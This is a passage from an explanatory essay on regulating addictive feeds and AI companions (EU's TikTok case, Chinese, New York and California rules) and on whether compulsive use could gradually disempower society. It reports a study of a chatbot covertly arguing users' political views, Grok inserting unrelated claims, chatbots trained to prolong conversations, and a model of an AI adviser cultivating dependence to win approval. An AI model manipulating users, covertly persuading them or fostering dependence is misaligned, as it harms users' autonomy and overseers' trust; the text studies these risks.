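The Commission issued another preliminary finding in July, on the protection of minors, and a further one on 6 November about TikTok's "For You" feed, which recommends more of whatever a person has already watched or liked. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes the result as "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches a few videos about sadness, isolation or body image gets an endless supply of them.

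Officials told reporters that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendation system. One said the case was "addressing a business model". *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day", because the alleged harm comes from repetition. They kept their methods secret so platforms couldn't game the tests.

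TikTok already had three remedies, and the Commission considers all of them inadequate:

- It uses "dispersion" techniques to vary what appears in the feed, but these are ineffective.
- Users can refresh their feed, which helps only briefly.
- Users can tap "not interested", which stops working after a while.

The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to what people explicitly say they want, stop relying on viewing time to recommend videos, and make its controls easier to reach. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distorted its platform's architecture and its commitment to safety. It said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*).

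TikTok's 2025 risk assessment, which Isola examined, makes that reply harder to accept. It acknowledges that repeated exposure to permitted videos can harm wellbeing. TikTok rated the remaining risk from a broad category of "online engagement" as medium, partly because it had removed many videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals can't show whether dispersion works. TikTok also reported how many people had adopted its user controls, but not what happened afterwards. If a million people tapped "not interested", the adoption figure would be high even if the same videos returned a week later.

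TikTok may have had the means to run a better test. Martin describes an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, which showed that the company had kept a control group of about 10% of users who did not receive its design changes against repeated harmful content. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide.

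His death shows the problem with using a holdout for every kind of change, although it doesn't prove that the missing feature would have saved him. A company can easily defend keeping people on an older version while it tests a feature that might make the app more compelling, but it has a much weaker case when the older version lacks a protection that it already has reason to think vulnerable people need. It could instead test such a protection briefly, with consent, and exclude anyone who shows signs of distress.

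### Would removing viewing time help?

Viewing time includes minutes people regret as well as minutes they enjoy, but removing it from a feed's ranking doesn't necessarily bring the feed closer to what people want.

In the invented feed described earlier, with equal weights, a friend's photo ranked first, a bicycle repair video second and an angry political post third. If the software ignores lingering but still counts likes and replies, which are also forms of engagement, the scores become 0.32 for the photo, 0.15 for the political post and 0.09 for the repair video. The angry post overtakes the useful video because people rarely like or comment on instructions for fixing a chain.

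The other half of the Commission's request therefore matters more. If the feed asked the person what they wanted and they chose repair videos, giving that answer a large enough weight would put the video first again. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what people said they wanted, the tweets in the feed were less angry, but fewer came from political opponents.

Relying on explicit preferences also answers much of the charge of paternalism. A regulator that decides adults have watched enough sad videos substitutes its judgement for theirs, but one that requires TikTok to obey an adult's request for fewer enforces that adult's own judgement, which is the standard that separates compulsive use from strong preference. Some adults may ask for more sad videos, and some people with depression may find them comforting. The Commission's concern with repetition would still apply to those requests,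 so its approach would conflict with relying on explicit preferences.

A company could also satisfy the wording of a rule while changing very little. In September 2026 the Commission proposed a KIDS Act that would stop platforms from relying *solely* on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials said the TikTok case had directly inspired this provision. Under a literal reading, a platform could comply by giving engagement 99% of the weight and stated preferences 1%. Isola suggests a better standard for the TikTok case, which would judge the company's measures by whether they reduce how often, and for how long, people receive recommendations that are harmful because they repeat.

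TikTok can inspect the evidence and respond before the Commission decides. AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026) reports that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, risks a fine next year of up to 6% of its turnover. Tech Policy Press cites a report that the company hoped for as much as $186 billion in turnover for 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion, or more than 1,800 times Kaley's award. Officials acknowledged that other platforms also push users into rabbit holes. Isola argues that any large platform with a similar feed now has reason to check its own.

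### China's rules for companion apps

China's rules specifically for AI companions took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, wrote them with four other government bodies. They apply to services that offer "sustained emotional interaction" through text, images, audio or video, and exclude tools for customer service, work, education and scientific research, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026).

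Providers may not make users' dependence a goal of the service or encourage addictive use. They must show a reminder to people who have used a companion continuously for more than two hours, show a pop-up when they detect signs of dependence, and intervene when someone is in extreme distress. Users have the right to copy or delete their chat histories. In the draft published in December 2025, minors needed a guardian's consent to use an emotional companion, and providers had to offer a minors' mode with time limits and parental controls.

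The ban on seeking dependence comes closest to stopping the process at its first step. But companies hardly ever list dependence as a goal. Chai, for example, rewarded longer conversations because it assumed people were enjoying them. To enforce the ban against a company like that, a regulator would have to examine what the company's training rewards and decide when rewarding longer conversations amounts to seeking dependence.

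The two-hour reminder is much easier to check, but it would reach few people. In Fang and colleagues' month-long trial of ChatGPT, even the heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes a day. Someone with a serious problem could also stay under the limit. Three 110-minute conversations total five and a half hours, but they would trigger no reminder if the timer restarted after each break. British slot players likewise had shorter sessions but more of them.

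Detecting dependence could help such a person, but Nguyen and colleagues' detectors couldn't reliably identify compulsive return. The rule also requires providers to monitor intimate conversations, though China limits how they may share this data with third parties.

Xinhua reports that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of China's major AI platforms, announced around the same time that they were suspending their AI agent features. It doesn't say that the new rules were the reason. If they were, the companies may have found it safer to withdraw a feature than to show that it complied. Withdrawing the feature would reduce compulsive use but take it away from everyone who was using it happily.

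Chinese officials have some grounds for concern. Xinhua cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which more than a fifth said they would rather talk only to AI than to other people. But some may have said so because of a bad week at school, and their answers don't show that AI created the preference.

### What happened when China capped gaming

China's earlier limits on video games are an example of a government setting the hours itself. In November 2019 it limited minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days and three hours on public holidays, with no play between 10 pm and 8 am. Since September 2021 it has allowed them to play only from 8 pm to 9 pm on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. Players have to register under their real names so that companies can tell who is under 18.

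*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) tested China's 2019 limits using records of about 7 billion hours of play. It defined heavy play as more than four hours a day, six days a week. After the limits took effect, accounts were 1.14 times as likely to play heavily in any given week. Zendle and colleagues had decided in advance to treat only a doubling or halving as meaningful, so they concluded that heavy play hadn't meaningfully changed.

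The result is good reason not to assume that a legal limit changes behaviour, but the records didn't include players' ages, and the limits applied only to minors. If minors were a tenth of all heavy players and the rule halved heavy play among them, the total would fall by only 5%, and an unrelated rise among adults could easily hide that. The records also came only from games that used one company's software, and they can't show what the much stricter limits of 2021 did.

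Evasion is another possible explanation. A child who plays on a parent's account looks like an adult in the records and to the company. Norway's limits on gambling losses were harder to avoid because every player needed a personal card. A comparable system for chatbots would require people to identify themselves before asking about their health or their marriage. That would be a large loss of privacy for adults, most of whom don't have the problem it is meant to prevent.

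The caps are also the clearest case of paternalism among these measures. They apply equally to a child who can't stop and a child who plays happily for four hours every Saturday, regardless of what either intended. Such paternalism is easier to justify for a ten-year-old than for an adult, since parents and schools already limit what children do. China hasn't extended the hourly caps to adult gamers, and adults can keep using companion apps after the two-hour reminder.

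### Reminders in New York and California

American states have mostly chosen lighter rules. New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. A provider must tell people at the start of an interaction that they aren't communicating with a human, and again at least every three hours after that. It must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

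California's SB 243, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires companies to disclose that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind that user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. They must have a procedure to prevent the chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and measures to keep sexually explicit images from minors. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

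SB 243 went much further when it was introduced in January 2025. One clause would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions, and from encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates". The reward patterns it described closely match the schedules that kept Ferster and Skinner's pigeons pecking. Legislators removed this clause before the bill passed.

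The deleted clause would have directly covered Chai's training method, but it would have been very hard to apply. A chatbot gives different answers to the same question, some more satisfying than others, so almost any conversation provides rewards at unpredictable intervals. Making a chatbot more accurate could also increase usage. A narrower rule might have banned companies from selecting replies for their tendency to prolong conversations, or required them to let users leave after saying goodbye.

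Without that clause, the law does not restrict most engagement optimization. A company that meets its duties on disclosure, breaks and safety can still train its AI for longer conversations and have it answer a goodbye with "one more thing". The break reminder comes after three hours, even later than China's, and a minor who claims to be an adult may never see it.

Reminders may do little for the people who do see them. Participants in the British trial of friendly chatbots knew they were talking to AI and became attached anyway. Someone who stays up late with a companion usually knows it is an AI too, so they learn nothing from the disclosure. The suggestion to take a break is more promising, because it interrupts the conversation and gives the person a moment to decide whether to continue. A company could test it by showing the suggestion at random times and recording who leaves and who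 is later glad to have left.

Even requiring a reminder can raise a First Amendment problem, because the government is forcing a company to speak. Colorado passed a law requiring social media platforms to warn users under 18 about effects on mental health after an hour of use in a day, or if they were online between 10 pm and 6 am. NetChoice sued, and a federal judge blocked the law in November 2025 while the case continued.

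The scientific dispute matters to the free speech objection because US courts are more willing to let governments require companies to state plain, uncontroversial facts than contested opinions. A required warning that "This app may harm your mental health" is easier to challenge in court than "You are talking to an AI," because researchers still argue about the harm. A state that wanted a stronger warning could require the company to show each user a fact from its own records, such as "You planned to spend 30 minutes here today and have spent 95."

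## Whether compulsive use could disempower a whole society

The verdicts and laws against addictive design came from juries, regulators and legislatures that still worked. For link 5 to hold, compulsive use would have to weaken such institutions, or the public's control over them, faster than the institutions could respond.

### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, so companies need people both to make things and to buy them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and they need most people to obey the law voluntarily. Customs and ideologies need people to pass them on, so those that ruin their followers tend to disappear with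 them.

This protection is easy to overlook because nobody has lived without it. The closest example is a rentier state, whose government lives on oil or similar income instead of taxes. Such a government can buy the loyalty of elites and the army and pay less attention to everyone else. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, Kulveit and colleagues expect that other governments would gradually come to behave similarly, even if they still held elections. They call this gradual disempowerment and think it could become permanent.

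Hardly any of their case depends on compulsive use. In one paragraph, they warn that AI-driven content could "converge into superstimuluses far more potent than current social media networks" and turn people into passive consumers of culture. In a few lines elsewhere, they predict that AI will find psychological weaknesses more efficiently than A/B testing and recommendation algorithms have. Most of the paper is about AI replacing people because it does their jobs better or more cheaply.

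A superstimulus triggers an evolved appetite more strongly than anything in the environment where the appetite evolved. A candy bar, for example, has more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything our distant ancestors ate. An online essay from 2007 used video games to explain why competition could produce ever stronger superstimuli. In its example, which uses guessed percentages, making a game 5% more addictive wins over half of a rival's customers. Every company then has to keep making its games more addictive or lose its market, even if players become so absorbed that they lose their jobs and can't pay the subscription.

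The essay's argument does not fit easily with the argument about institutions. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose power when nobody needs them, but a company that sells attention needs its users, and its advertisers need those users to have money. Compulsive use would therefore have to contribute indirectly, by making people less able to defend their position while AI takes over the work. It could use up their time, make AI systems hard to switch off, or give a few companies control over what people see and ask for.

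### Less time for politics and family

The 48 minutes a day that Allcott and colleagues attributed to self-control problems come to about 290 hours a year. Voting, following the news and going to a few local meetings would take much less than that.

But people who get this time back may not spend it on public life. Phone users who set limits spent about half of the saved time on other apps, and people whom Guess and colleagues moved to chronological feeds showed no significant change in political knowledge.

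The evidence on family life is more worrying. In the French trial by Fréget and colleagues, people who had daily personal conversations with AI spent less time with friends and family. But the trial lasted only 28 days, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) notes that there is no conclusive evidence yet of AI replacing human relationships over the long term. The 2007 essay also suggested that birth rates may be falling because markets keep offering more tempting alternatives to having children. It gave no data, and birth rates in many rich countries began falling long before video games existed.

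A lonelier society doesn't necessarily govern itself worse. A company running a six-month holdout could test part of the connection between loneliness and self-government by also asking both groups whether they had voted, volunteered or been to a public meeting.

### Systems that are costly to switch off

Users' attachment to GPT-4o delayed its retirement by about six months, but OpenAI had a replacement it preferred and went ahead.

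Attachment might have more influence on lawmakers. Jedlička imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of companies, workers and service firms that depend on AI for their income, and suggests that people who have bonded with AI could also become its advocates. A small group can have a lot of political influence if its members care much more than everyone else. In a country with 50 million voters, 0.15% is 75,000 people, enough to flood a legislature with letters. But the parents of children harmed by chatbots care just as much, and have already sued companies.

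Ordinary reliance is probably a bigger obstacle than compulsive use. A hospital that schedules all its operations with AI can't easily switch the system off, even if none of its staff use AI for longer than they intend. Kulveit and colleagues add that as more of culture and social life passes through AI, people who avoid it will miss out, much as students do when they don't use TikTok. They compare the possible result to needing a lawyer to deal with the courts.

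Sharma and colleagues describe how something similar could happen at work. Teams of people and AI might produce work that reflects human values less well than the work people would do without AI. If those teams are also faster or more capable, they will outcompete people working without AI, and a growing share of important work will reflect human values less well. This could happen even if no one used AI compulsively, so it supports the idea of gradual disempowerment but not the claim about compulsive use.

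### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In May 2025 Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The episode raised the worry that a company could change what millions of people believe by quietly editing a chatbot's instructions. People who can't stop using the chatbot seem especially vulnerable to this.

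Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how well this works. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from three American states. After four weeks of use, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 participants to groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could without arousing suspicion. The others used an ordinary version, and some then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

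| | Covert, over eight weeks | Open, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude to basic income | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Change in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words on the subject per conversation | 54 | 212 |
| Increase in the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 standard deviations | 1.55 standard deviations |

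The 1-point change is too small to distinguish from zero. The change on the broader attitude scale is only just large enough.

Covert persuasion failed partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks the message had reached only a third of the group, so the researchers added an economic news story and some suggested topics to the service. Even then, 40% of the group never saw the message. Those who did see it shifted their views by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

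The third of participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings for persuasion had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest openings, but their opinions moved no further. This is evidence against the idea that heavy exposure makes people easy to steer. The persuasion appeared to have a larger effect on people who had used the service most before it began, though most such differences between groups could be due to chance.

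The covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less inclined to keep using it, although they didn't use it significantly less during the eight weeks. A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot therefore has a reason not to manipulate their political views.

Velez and colleagues point out that a determined company could go further, for example by training a model to be persuasive instead of only giving it instructions. The study also lasted only eight weeks, which is short compared with years of daily use, and it didn't select people who were attached to a chatbot. But persuasion was probably easier in the study because the researchers chose a subject on which people don't have firm views and paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

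An earlier part of the experiment may be more relevant to companies that sell engagement. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either praised social media or gave a balanced view. The praise made people's opinions of social media 0.17 standard deviations more favourable, and an effect of 0.10 standard deviations remained three weeks later. A company that can't win many votes on basic income might still sway its users' opinions of its own products, or of a law that would restrict them.

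If the 1-point change is real, it could also decide a close election. But if the chatbot reached 30% of voters, the result would move by only 0.3 points, and a rival chatbot could push the other way. People rarely talk to chatbots about politics. In one week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

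Feeds have more chances to influence people's political opinions, because they show people political posts they didn't ask for. X's algorithm moved opinions by 0.12 standard deviations in seven weeks. The two experiments measured different opinions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that ranking what people see may influence them more than inserting arguments into their chats.

### Reasons to expect societies to cope

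Severe harm from addictive products falls on a minority. Only 2% of the Instagram users in Anderson and Wood's survey met the criteria for addiction, and countries function with larger shares of adults who have serious drinking problems. This is good reason to doubt that a whole population will become helpless, but small effects on nearly everyone could still change how a country votes, even if they didn't ruin anyone's life.

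Novelty also wears off, as it did with the warm chatbots in the British trial. But participants grew sadder about stopping, so the people who most need to stop may not do so even when they get bored.

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critique of Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, while others copy those who flourish. It adds that a slow problem gives people time to understand and respond to it. This kind of correction works best when everyone can see the damage, as when a gambler loses a house. It would work less well for the Claude users who adopted false beliefs and rated those conversations highly.

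Societies have also restricted harmful products after long fights. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry's decades-long campaign to influence governments and public attitudes, yet many countries eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and banned indoor smoking and most cigarette advertising. Norway took eight years to remove its slot machines. It is unclear whether a response that takes years can keep up with AI products that change every few months.

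Critics made similar predictions about television, which they feared would leave citizens passive and unable to think. The worst predictions were exaggerated. Television changed politics and family life, but countries with a set in almost every home still voted governments out and passed laws about broadcasting. Jedlička warns that this kind of reassurance is subject to survivorship bias, because only the societies that escaped past dangers are still here to draw the lesson. Unlike television, AI can also replace the people who make decisions, as well as entertain them.

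*Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a reply to Kulveit and colleagues on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, observes that an individual has always had almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, but societies hardly ever unite like that. It predicts that AI systems in China and America will be just as unlikely to collude, so checks and balances will probably last. That is a strong objection to the idea that one company could control what everybody sees. But rivals can make their products more tempting without colluding, by copying whatever works for the others.

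Jedlička mainly objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out feedback that makes things better and describe only feedback that makes them worse. In these accounts, people only look on, although English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. The accounts also rest on the assumption that much the same thing will happen everywhere, even though the EU, China and the United States already regulate AI differently. He expects people who resent AI to organize politically, and the recent verdicts and laws on addictive design suggest that this has begun.

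Jedlička's critique makes a smooth decline into helplessness seem less likely, but he doesn't estimate how strong any of these forces are. Some could also work in AI's favour, since people who feel that AI limits their freedom may rebel while others grow attached to it and defend it. He accepts that events could unfold as the gradual accounts describe for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

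### What would make the loss permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and any realistic way to regain it. Handing decisions to AI doesn't meet this definition if people can still take them back. They also insist that each step towards permanent disempowerment needs its own evidence.

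Compulsive use looks fairly reversible by this standard. Most Norwegian slot machine players stopped when the machines disappeared, and phone users whom Allcott and colleagues paid to cut back were still spending less time on the apps weeks after the payments ended. A country that could still pass a law against an addictive chatbot would not have lost control permanently, however many of its people were hooked.

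The loss could last longer if people forgot how to do without AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues, without data, that institutions could come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, delegate more to AI, and let human abilities decline until nobody can challenge the results. The clinicians' decline in detecting tumours after three months with AI is evidence that skills can fade, but it doesn't show that people can't relearn them.

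Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, adds that the institutions that would set limits on AI are made up of people who use it. A legislator who asks a chatbot whether chatbots need regulating may not get an independent opinion.

Force would be a more durable barrier to change than habit. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even dictators have needed soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. If AI replaced them, a government could ignore strikes and protests, and people who later wanted to change course might be unable to. This could happen even if nobody used AI compulsively. Compulsive use would matter earlier, if it kept people from objecting while they could still strike effectively and their votes still counted.

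### Whether the AI would need an aim of its own

An AI wouldn't have to want power for any of this to happen. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to adopt AI for profit, governments to adopt it to keep up with rivals, and individuals to adopt it because it helps them.

Oberman's mathematical model shows how an AI adviser could build up reliance even if its only reward were users' approval. In each exchange, the adviser can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less useful one that makes the user more dependent. The less useful answer lowers approval at first, but users who rely on the adviser question it less and rate its later answers more highly. In one example, such an answer lowers approval by 0.1 points immediately and raises it by 0.01 points in each later exchange. If future approval counts as much as present approval, the gains make up for the loss after ten more exchanges.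 The same reward can therefore favour honest help in a short relationship and dependence in a long one. Oberman assumes that reliance raises approval, and doesn't measure how often this happens with real users.

People might still have aims, though. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that if AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted, those owners would keep their power while everyone else lost theirs. It guesses that either this outcome or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals is about ten times as likely as all humans losing power to AI that is properly under control.

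The critique also tries to make the best case against its own view. In this scenario, companies sell subtly addictive AI that flatters its users, and most people come to prefer AI that plays down what they are losing. A few still want the truth, but others take their warnings as personal attacks. The critique describes this scenario as more convincing than expected but still unlikely, partly because the companies' own staff would have strong reasons to want truthful AI for themselves.

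Whether an AI or its owner had gained control might make little difference to people who had lost any say over their government, but the remedies would differ. Courts can rule against an owner and legislatures can break up a company, provided they act while the owner still depends on them.
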